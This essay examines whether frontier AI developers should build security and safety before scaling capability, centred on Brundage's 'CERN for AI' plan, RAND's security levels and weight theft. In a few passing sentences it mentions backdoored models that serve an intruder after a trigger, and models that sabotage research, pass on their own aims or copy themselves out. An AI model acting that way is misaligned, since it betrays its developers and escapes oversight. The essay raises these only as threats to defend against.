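# Sequencing safety, security and capability in frontier AI: whether to build foundations before scaling

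## Safety, security and capability: what is being put in order

Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, divide their money, staff time and computing power among capability (making models stronger), safety (making them less likely to cause harm) and security (protecting them from theft and sabotage). They can, and to some extent do, work on all three at once, but chips and experienced engineers are scarce, so a team working on one is not working on the others. Sequencing is the question of how much safety and security work should come before the next advance in capability. It arises both for a single company and for a joint project between countries and companies.

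### Three kinds of investment

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it is safe or well protected. The standard way to invest in capability is to do a larger training run. A company applies the method behind its present model using more chips for longer, and gets a model that writes better software or solves harder scientific problems.

Safety covers the measures and research that make a system less likely to cause serious harm, whether through its own behaviour or through how people use it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) counts testing, alignment (work to give a model the aims its developer intended) and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as part of safety. Interpretability researchers might record a model's internal activity as it gives true and false answers, and look for a pattern that accompanies the false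 ones. If they find one, the developer can use it to trigger an alarm.

Security is the protection of models, algorithms and data centres against theft, tampering, leaks and unauthorised use. A hardened data centre, for example, has no connection to outside networks, strictly controls who enters, and uses chips that resist interference. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, found only two kinds of AI data centre in existence, big insecure ones and small secure ones. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of models on a scale from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states.

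These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also improves the product. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes instead that companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that counted capability research as safety would then pay the full cost and share the gains with its competitors. Security also overlaps with safety, since an intruder who can alter a model's training can alter its behaviour.

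### Making, using and copying a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. During training, the developer's computers feed the model large amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the weights so that its next predictions are slightly better. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or for answering as the developer wants. When customers ask the trained model a question, computers use the weights to calculate an answer, a process the industry calls inference.

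A very expensive training run produces a file of model weights, which Brundage calls "just a list of numbers". Keeping the weights secure means keeping them secret. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring or rules of use, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Algorithmic secrets are the know-how for running the early and late stages of training better, or for serving answers with fewer chips. They spread through code, documents and employees who change jobs. A rival can also gain from a model without obtaining its weights or its secrets, by training its own model on the answers (distillation). The AI Futures Project lists both distillation and theft as reasons why slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too.

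Compute, meaning the chips and data-centre time that all of this runs on, is much harder to steal. Gan uses an estimate that the amount used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the same chips can often be used for any of the three. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, which show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

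That division has no separate share for security, which mainly requires engineers, buildings and sacrifices in performance rather than chip time. Brundage describes a trade-off between cheap chips and secure ones, and notes that a full-size model does not fit into the parts of current chips that best resist theft. Calculations that count only compute will tend to omit these requirements.

### Four points at which work can wait

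Anyone who proposes delaying capability has to say which stage of the process to delay, because the drawbacks of a delay and the protection it provides differ a good deal between stages.

Pooling means combining the computing power, staff and trade secrets of several companies or countries in one project. Brundage's plan puts security first, safety second and pooled capability third. The partners would cooperate on security and safety from the start, but would not share their capability insights or chips until those foundations were in place. They could begin negotiating the legal and commercial terms early. Delaying pooling does not by itself slow anyone, because each company goes on training its own models in competition with the others. It does postpone the joint project and any restraint that project could exercise if it were dominant.

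Delaying training goes much further, because there is then no new, more capable model to steal, misuse or lose control of. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by requiring that all compute serve outside customers. The group concedes that some progress would continue during a pause. Companies might prepare training data for later use, and their staff would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Chips or methods that accumulate unused during a pause, and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends, are known as an overhang.

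A company can use a finished model internally for its own research long before releasing it to the public, and a model that writes the code for its successor speeds up that successor's development. One of the AI Futures Project's options would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Customers might then have a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, reversing the usual order. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to the next model.

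Finally, a developer can finish a model and hold back its public release, or release it in stages, starting with a small vetted group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) favours a late pause of roughly this kind for many parameter settings in his models. Developers would move quickly to artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, and then stop briefly before full deployment. This lets people study and test the finished system. Delaying release also keeps dangerous abilities from ordinary users, but it does little to prevent theft of the model's weights or to limit the company's own use of the model.

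A year's delay in release and a year's delay in training can look the same to a customer but protect against different things. What starts and ends the delay also matters. Under many company policies, a delay starts when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It can end with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated step. A delay with a fixed end date ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, for instance, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

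### Differential technological development

The idea that order matters predates today's AI industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. A ban that holds almost everywhere can be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence the rate at which technologies arrive and, potentially, their sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others.

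Bostrom argued that in nanotechnology, defensive systems should be in place before many independent powers have offensive ones, because a technology that many hold is extremely hard to contain. In biology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. Readers today might be surprised that he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its own dangers. He reasoned that it could help with the other dangers and shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. The principle does not determine which technology is the hazard and which the remedy, so applying it requires a judgement about each pair.

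Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). When the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) reviewed its history, people were applying it mainly to synthetic biology and advanced AI. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea more fully for policymakers. Its model case is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies ahead of the market and so reduced the harm from older ones. The paper recommends delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk while advancing three kinds that lower it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes. In AI, a tool that finds software flaws before attackers do would be defensive, an alignment method would be a safety technology, and a less efficient but more controllable model would be a substitute.

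The approach Sandbrink and colleagues propose requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are "sometimes viable" and present the approach as one lens among several. The first condition is especially hard to meet for frontier AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

Changing the order of work is different from changing its overall speed, although the two are often proposed together. Gan's model shows the difference. If a company takes extra compute for safety research from its customers, capability research keeps its share and every new level of capability arrives on its original date, so only the order changes. If the company takes the compute from capability research, both the order and the speed change. If it stops all research and gives every chip to customers, as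 in the simplest kind of pause, only the speed changes, because everything arrives later and the company learns nothing more about safety in the meantime. Front-loading, which means doing a larger share of the safety and security work early, covers the first two cases.

### Danger by the month and danger by the step

Whether slowing down helps depends on the kind of danger. Gan compares AI development to a mountain climb. Each night in a high camp brings some chance of a storm, so a party that stays twice as long runs about twice the risk. But an icy slope above the camp stays just as dangerous however long the climbers wait, unless they use the time to fix ropes.

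A state risk is danger that builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability. A step risk is danger that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however fast the developer makes it. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book. It gives asteroids as the textbook state risk, since a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029, and treats AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. Gan argues that AI is both, because a model in use has repeated chances to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions, and training a stronger one is dangerous in itself. Theft is a state risk, because weights on a poorly guarded server are exposed for as long as they stay there.

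Economists describe the risk of a catastrophe with a hazard rate, the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that the catastrophe happens in that period. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

In an invented example, a company's present model carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the step to its successor carries a hazard of 0.20. If the company takes the step after six months, the total hazard is 0.26 and the probability of catastrophe is 23 percent. If it waits a year and does nothing with the extra time, the total rises to 0.32 and the probability to 27 percent. If it spends the extra six months on research that halves the hazard of the step, the total falls to 0.22 and the probability to 20 percent. Whether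 waiting reduces the risk in this example depends on how the company uses the time.

The same reasoning explains why early safety work might be worth more than late work. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, so a result obtained today lowers the danger of every later model to which it still applies. A secure data centre similarly protects whatever a company trains there. The condition that safety results still apply to later models is a serious one, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

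State risk also comes from outside AI. People die of diseases that better technology might cure, and other catastrophes may strike before advanced AI arrives. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable in his 2014 book, largely because he judged these background dangers low compared with the danger of the step to advanced AI. By the same logic, someone who judges them high will want to take the step sooner.

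### The choice in late 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice because AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, then examined the case in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how much automation would speed up capability gains. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives only a year and a half after AI that fully automates coding.

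There is also little time to wait. A lead is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its closest rival, and Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months. A developer in that position has a fixed stock of chips, engineers and money. Putting them into a hardened data centre or safety research may shorten its lead, while putting them into a larger training run produces a model that others may steal or misuse and that it may be unable to control. The developer has to decide which to fund first.

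## A plan that puts security first, safety second and pooled capability third

Brundage argues that security should come first, and that rival companies and countries should build it together. He set out the plan in a long blog post after leaving OpenAI. The post probably dates from December 2024, since he treats that month's launch of ChatGPT Pro as current news.

Brundage calls the project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory where many countries share the cost and management of accelerators that most of them could not afford alone. He wants a civilian project on that pattern that would begin with a few companies and countries, grow steadily, and eventually lead the world in AI capability. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* uses the label differently, for a European institution modelled on ARPA, an American agency that funds high-risk research.

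Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each now help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable models. A single project far ahead of the rest could also take more time on safety when it needed to, which is hard for companies that are nearly level.

### The four steps

In the first step, the partners design and build secure chips and data centres. Brundage thinks governments will have to push for protective features as standard, because single companies have little bargaining power with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, while demand for its products is so high. The partners would also develop location trackers and tamper-proof identity numbers for chips, and then build very large secure sites. One option is a joint venture in which companies share guards and a government power supply but keep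 their chips separate. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives another reason to act jointly: a company that invests heavily in security on its own is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not follow.

Because secure buildings do not protect know-how that people carry in their heads, Brundage would try out segmentation, dividing algorithmic secrets among teams so that one leaker cannot take them all. Skilled attackers, perhaps from the US National Security Agency, would test the defences regularly. Clear rules would state who can see the model's intended behaviour and who can change it. The security step succeeds when nobody can remove model weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Brundage thinks the project as a whole should not be secret, because secrecy would shut out useful criticism and lead other countries to suspect an attempt to race ahead.

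In the second step the partners pool their safety work. Companies would let experts from competing firms attack their models to find flaws, which is known as red teaming. AI systems would do a growing share of the safety research under human supervision. Outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable models, on site or through special interfaces. Today they mostly study published models that are somewhat behind the frontier. Security comes before safety partly because a project can give outsiders access to its best model more freely if they cannot steal it.

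The partners would also merge their safety policies into one plan for scaling up, and ask governments and the public how much risk to accept. Brundage's example is whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next tier of capability.

The partners pool their resources to advance capability only in the third step, concentrating on one or a few systems. They would test these systems at agreed milestones, for instance each time training compute grew by a set factor. Brundage considers this the most dangerous step if the partners take it carelessly. He expects the result to outperform any human organisation on any well-specified task that can be done on a computer.

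In the fourth step, distribution, the project would apply its best system to problems in fields such as medicine and give the world remote access to it, perhaps with limits on use. It could offer weaker versions on easier terms, install them in secure data centres abroad, or publish their weights, which nobody can undo. Brundage leaves open how companies would earn money from what they had built together, which a company would want to know before deciding whether to join.

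He abbreviates this to "the 5-4-5 plan": level 5 security, then level 4 safety, then level 5 capability. The first number is RAND's SL5, and the other two refer to published scales for safety and capability, which he links to without naming. Each number is the top of its own scale, so the 4 does not mean that he would accept less safety than security. However, the partners must achieve the security level, while for safety he asks them to "figure out how to achieve" it before they scale up.

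### The argument for this order

Brundage describes his reasoning as "first things first". Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Pooling algorithmic secrets and computing power would raise capability quickly.
2. With present security, other parties, including reckless ones, would probably steal the result.
3. The partners have no clear plan for keeping much more capable systems safe.
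4. Work done beforehand can greatly reduce both dangers.
5. Waiting to pool does less harm than pooling unprepared.

The partners should therefore build security and safety before pooling capability. Brundage states the first three premises explicitly, but the conclusion also depends on the last two.

He supports the first premise by noting that each frontier company holds much less than half of the relevant compute. New results from one company also seem to surprise the others fairly often, which suggests that their secrets only partly overlap. Chips that ran automated safety research in the second step could move to capability research in the third. He concedes that capability may rise by a smaller factor than compute. If the gain from pooling turned out to be small, both the order of the steps and the third step itself would matter much less.

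The case for putting security first rests mostly on the second premise. A thief would get the product of everyone's combined effort in one break-in. Theft could therefore shrink the lead that is supposed to let the project slow down for safety.

The fourth premise is easier to accept for security than for safety, since safety results may not carry over to later models.

The fifth has the least support. Because companies keep training their own models in the meantime, the order prevents only the theft or misuse of the extra capability that pooling would bring. Members can protect their own models by moving them into the shared secure sites early, but the plan does nothing for companies that stay out. If one company reached a dangerous level of capability alone while the partners were still building those sites, the security and safety work would come too late. The argument therefore depends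 on the first two steps being fairly quick, and Brundage gives no dates for them.

Brundage's order would also leave the partners better off if the project failed. He wants governments and companies to pursue SL5 whether or not anyone builds a CERN for AI, and he says his idea is not all or nothing. If the partners fell out after the first step, they would still have better chips and more secure data centres, whereas if they had pooled capability first, they would have a more powerful but poorly guarded model that several parties could claim.

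### How strict the order is

Brundage says repeatedly that the steps would overlap. Capability would keep advancing during the first two, and the partners would run pilots, for example of new safety measures, at every level of capability. They could also sell by-products and publish scientific results before the third step, so supporters would not have to wait until the end for a return. His aim is to "frontload" the foundations as much as possible.

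With these qualifications, the plan shifts joint effort from mostly security to mostly safety, and then to capability. Its one firm rule is to delay pooling secrets and chips for capability. The security step has a reasonably clear test of completion, because outsiders can try to steal the weights. The safety step has no such test yet, because its task is to work out the milestones and risk thresholds that would provide one. Partners impatient for capability could therefore declare the safety work good enough, and the plan as written gives the others little basis for objecting.

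### Starting with one percent

A company that gives up chips or secrets for a joint project falls behind the others if they don't then do the same. Brundage suggests two ways to address this problem. The first is for companies to take turns increasing their contributions in small steps. Company A allocates 1 percent of its compute to the project, company B does the same, A goes to 3 percent, and so on. If the partners design the process well, nobody takes a large commercial or military risk in a single step.

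The size of each increase matters a good deal. If each company tripled its share every round, the shares would run 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 percent, and in the last round whichever company moved first would be 54 percentage points ahead of its partner. If shares rose by only two points a round, neither company would be very exposed, but passing half would take 26 rounds, or more than two years at one round a month.

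Turn-taking also works better for sharing compute than for sharing know-how, because a company can take its chips back next month if its partner cheats, but it cannot take back a training method that the partner's engineers have understood. This fits Brundage's order fairly well, since companies can provide chips for safety research early and share their secrets only at the third step.

His second device is an assurance contract, which takes effect only when enough parties have signed. Six companies might each promise a tenth of their compute if at least five sign. If only four do, nobody owes anything, so no company risks acting alone by signing.

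Some people in the industry do seem to have conditional preferences of this kind. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange at Davos in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, and added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as human-level AI came near. His answer to a hypothetical question binds nobody, and it concerned only a pause, which would require less of a company than sharing its secrets. Offering companies a contract could at least test whether such statements are sincere.

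The contract solves the problem of getting the parties to sign, but each must still check that the others comply. Brundage says that more work on verification would show what is possible between countries that distrust each other. He also suspects that governments would have to grant special permission under competition law, which he believes makes no exception for safety.

### Four objections and his replies

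Brundage acknowledges that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. To reduce that risk, he would give its leaders suitable incentives, avoid voting rules that reduce every decision to the lowest common denominator, and let private companies do whatever they do better. He also wants a plan for winding the project down if it fails.

These aims are sensible, but a past joint project gives some reason for doubt. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) compares the joint project he proposes to the F-35 fighter programme run by the United States and its allies, which he notes became notorious for cost overruns and delays. He also describes high-security government sites where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their own devices outside and need approval to travel to conferences. He expects such rules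 to severely hurt recruitment and slow research. Because Brundage's plan puts security first, the project would face these problems from the first day.

Concentration of power is a more serious worry, because a single leading project could dominate everyone else. Brundage wants to separate control over the capability from where it is located. He argues that CERN and electricity networks show that many parties can help govern a centralised facility. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and the most important decisions would need the widest agreement. A member with a secret project might use its vote to stall the others, so he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

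The comparison with electricity has an important weakness. A government can discipline a power company because it has courts and police that the company lacks, but it is unclear who could discipline a project whose systems outperform any human organisation. Segmentation also makes abuse harder to notice, because staff see only their own part of the project. Brundage recognises that segmentation may undermine outside trust and would give it up if it made that trust impossible. The project would then have to rely mainly on its advantage in compute to stay ahead.

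Brundage also relies on that advantage in his reply about outsiders, such as China or a secret project, who might overtake the partners. He expects the project to have more computing power and more talent, and to absorb ideas from everywhere while leaking few of its own. The compute figures support him for now. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent. But Brundage thinks that China may compete more directly on chips within several years, and his plan spends the early years on security and safety, so his reply is strongest if those two steps are short.

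Relative strength may also be the wrong measure. Brundage grants that some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, are probably dangerous in anyone's hands, however powerful the defenders' AI is. A small outside project could then do terrible harm without overtaking anyone. He would use the pooled project's AI, together with physical defences, to prepare society for such attacks. This is a reasonable answer, but it works only if the defences are ready before the weapons are.

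The last objection is that the partners may not have solved safety by the time they planned to scale up. In that case, Brundage would slow down during or after the second step, or partway through the third. The partners would move engineers and chips to beneficial applications in the meantime. The Institute for Progress makes a similar proposal for AI that automates AI research, in which companies would have incentives to move resources to new applications or to safety once risk passes a set threshold. Both proposals avoid leaving data centres idle, which would be wasteful and add to the pressure to end a slowdown early.

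Brundage says that slowing down would be easier because of the breathing room the project has created. But that breathing room comes from being far ahead, and the partners get far ahead by pooling capability, which they do last. During the second step, when they work on safety, the members are still separate companies racing each other, so slowing down would be nearly as hard as it is today. His argument works much better partway through the third step, up to a limit that he says depends on how capable the outsiders are.

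### Where other joint projects put security and safety

Belfield proposes a five-phase partnership between allied democracies and private companies, led by the United States. First, the members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips, because the current one will already be sold. Second, they build a data centre and train a frontier model. Third, if the pilot goes well, they repeat it on a larger scale, deciding every one or two years whether to continue. Fourth, they bring in the remaining private and national projects by giving the partnership first access to the best chips. Fifth, they negotiate with adversaries over monitoring and verification.

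Capability therefore comes much earlier than in Brundage's plan, but under strict conditions. Belfield requires the pilot to be secure against espionage by foreign states and to run safety tests before, during and after training. At the time he wrote, no company could reliably defend against even criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff. His second phase includes most of Brundage's first step but sets aside no separate time for it, so either the pilot has to wait until the security is in place or the members have to relax the requirement. Belfield ranks an allied project below a purely national one for security but above it for safety. For feasibility, he ranks it below both national and private projects.

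*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the order to each model separately. It assumes that the US government has taken over the development of human-level AI, without saying whether it should. Technical staff would have to present a safety case to an expert board before the main training run, after it, before any internal use, and before the model receives further permissions. They could continue each time only if a supermajority of the board approved. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people.

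She wants the project to stick strictly to this standard, but she thinks it may be impossible to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, so she concludes that pauses are "likely to be necessary". If she is right, the slowdown that Brundage treats as a contingency would be a normal part of the work. Her checkpoints also add something his second step lacks, a defined moment at which someone has the authority to refuse. Her seven features do not include a separate stage for security, although she says that the data centres used for training should have no outside connection.

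Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write for "bridge powers", countries that have considerable talent and money but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. These countries would pool compute, researchers and data, and share the first and most expensive stage of training. The researchers expect the cost of the leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and they warn that latecomers risk lasting weakness. In the plan, responsible development is a goal, a way to attract researchers and a selling point to industries that need reliable AI. Members could start training without first completing any security or safety stage.

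*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) takes this line of thought further. Leicht wrote it after the US government had used export controls to cut off access to Fable 5, then the leading model, including for allied countries. His project would probably begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and cost about 500 billion dollars over four years. More than half would pay for about three million chips in "somewhat secure datacenters". Another 80 billion would go to energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures to keep voters' support. He plans no separate stage for safety. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model within two years of its launch. Leicht doubts that any of this will happen, and says that readers may take the essay as a plan or as a demonstration of why it would never work.

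| Proposal | Members | First joint frontier model | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Companies and countries, eventually all | Third of four steps | First step | Second step, with tests during scaling |
| Belfield | US, allies and companies | Second of five phases | Condition of the pilot | Tests throughout each training run |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | US government | After the board's approval | No separate stage | Safety case at every checkpoint |
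| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | As early as possible | No separate stage | A goal alongside capability |
| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia at first | Within about two years | "Somewhat secure" from the start | No separate stage |

The order seems to depend largely on where the members start. Brundage and Belfield base their plan on the leading country, so they can imagine it giving up part of its lead to build foundations. Bridge powers have no lead to give up, and every year of preparation leaves them further behind. Training first may also be less dangerous for them, because a model well short of the frontier adds little to what the world already has. That justification stops applying as they catch up, which is the aim of both proposals for bridge powers.

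Members also need a reason to join. Belfield's pilot gives them a working model to use early, and both plans for bridge powers promise independence from American suppliers. Brundage asks members for years of work on security and safety before the main reward, pooled capability, with by-products to keep them interested. That may suit companies that fear harsher regulation, but it is less attractive to a government worried that someone will soon cut off its access to AI.

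The projects could also hinder each other. Leicht plans to hire about 150 senior researchers and some 3,000 other technical staff, many of them from the leading companies, and describes this as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage" because they would bring their employers' methods with them. Brundage's segmentation is designed to limit this kind of loss. If both projects went ahead, each would be a rogue competitor to the other, and the better Brundage's partners protected their secrets, the longer Leicht's project would take to reach the frontier.

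## Theft of models and what early security would prevent

Brundage puts security first because a thief could take the partners' combined work in a single break-in. The value of this order depends on what a thief would gain, how likely a theft is, and how long a defence takes to build. Time is a serious difficulty because the highest level of protection is estimated to take years, while a lead may last only months.

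### What a thief can take

Model weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on them because they are the product of everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and, to run the model, needs only chips and the model's architecture, which the weights file may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

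A model file's size makes it harder to steal. The file can run to terabytes, and the think tank IAPS notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorise that much or pass it on in conversation. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take nearly twelve days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice.

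Algorithmic secrets are much smaller, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to explain in a phone call. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much compute as the leader for the same result.

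A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains later, but applying it takes chips, data and good engineers. Weights are therefore more useful to a criminal gang, while methods may be worth more to a government or company that already has large data centres. Such a government or company might also want the weights, since they can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

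Distillation, or copying a model's behaviour through its outputs, requires no break-in, since an ordinary customer account may be enough. But the copy is only approximate, and the copier still has to pay for training. Most of the experts RAND interviewed agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including distillation, was very uncertain. Securing the weights does little to prevent distillation, so the developer has to limit how much each customer can query the model, look for suspicious patterns of use, or sell to fewer people.

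### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With the experts' help, they rated how easily five classes of attacker could use each of 38 methods of stealing model weights. They then defined a level of protection against each class, with each level including everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
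|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
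| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same government can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND assumes that the leading states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at top priority. A developer whose model is mildly interesting to a foreign intelligence service may therefore need SL4, and may need SL5 once that service makes stealing it a top priority. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

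The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed but unproven judgements about what should work.

RAND's 2024 security levels deal only with copying weights, and later work extends them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five parallel levels for algorithmic secrets, based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, proposes levels of protection against tampering. An intruder who alters a model during training could make it work normally for its owner until a trigger causes it to serve the intruder.

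The most detailed new work on SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and includes security engineers from frontier companies. They plan for an attack by about 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything public. The draft covers research code, training inputs and model outputs as well as weights. It also counts AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as insider threats, although its first version contains no measures specific to them.

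NIST, the US agency for technical standards, has also taken up the subject. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at the agency includes talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). In the same month, NIST published a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

### Why strong security takes years

Chip makers decide what protections a chip will have years before anyone can install it, so a developer that wants stronger protections has to ask for them while the next generation is being designed. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer learns nothing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because their protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. Commercial designs also generally don't account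 for physical attacks on the chip.

Buildings are hard to change as well. The draft standard follows the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which cover shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that admit one person at a time. Weights stay inside "weight enclaves", each within a single site, and a physical limit on outgoing data protects them even if every other measure fails. Data too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted disks.

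Thiergart and colleagues concede that this last rule may make it infeasible to spread one training run over several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. They speculate that sites might exchange updates once a day by carrying disks. A company that had already built its data centres around distributed training would have to change its method, accept weaker security or rebuild. If it had known the rule beforehand, it could have put the chips in one place.

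Staff vetting is slow for a different reason. The draft has five tiers of vetting, and people in the upper tiers face interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave. It leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against a state, or whether governments would have to help. A company also has to recruit and vet replacements before it can dismiss or reassign people who fail, or its work will stop.

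Compartments, which Brundage calls segmentation, are the hardest measure to add late. At the highest security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They expect this to be particularly difficult in AI research, where people often combine ideas from several areas. Engineers who already know the whole system keep that knowledge after the company introduces compartments, so compartments added late mainly protect what the company learns afterwards.

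RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before paying for the next, because the cost and effort rise sharply. But it advises a developer that must climb several levels within a few years to begin the slowest items of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

### Estimates of time and cost

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND came closest to giving a date for SL4 when it discussed confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. It thought this was feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

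Nevo, who led that study, later wrote in an undated essay, probably from mid-2025, that the United States would still be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its security depended on it. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not carry out their main training. A developer could also move a model to such a site in an emergency, if it discovered after training that the model was too dangerous to leave where it was.

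The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer would prepare the slow items in advance so that it could switch to full SL5 operation within six months of deciding to. The task force's draft standard gives no total cost.

A more recent design suggests that part of this work could be done sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 sites that only run finished models, and concludes that they could be built today with proven technology. The sites would have little connection to the outside world, fixed software and tight limits on who can enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. No such site is ready to use yet, and RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

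Brundage's plan gives no dates, but these estimates suggest how long its security step could take. If the task force is right, a step that aims at SL5 for training and research would take at least two years from early 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. Partners who stopped advancing capability until they reached SL5 would therefore lose their lead long before they finished. They could still do the slow work early if they did it alongside capability research and left the disruptive work for later.

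### Where developers stand, and what thieves have taken

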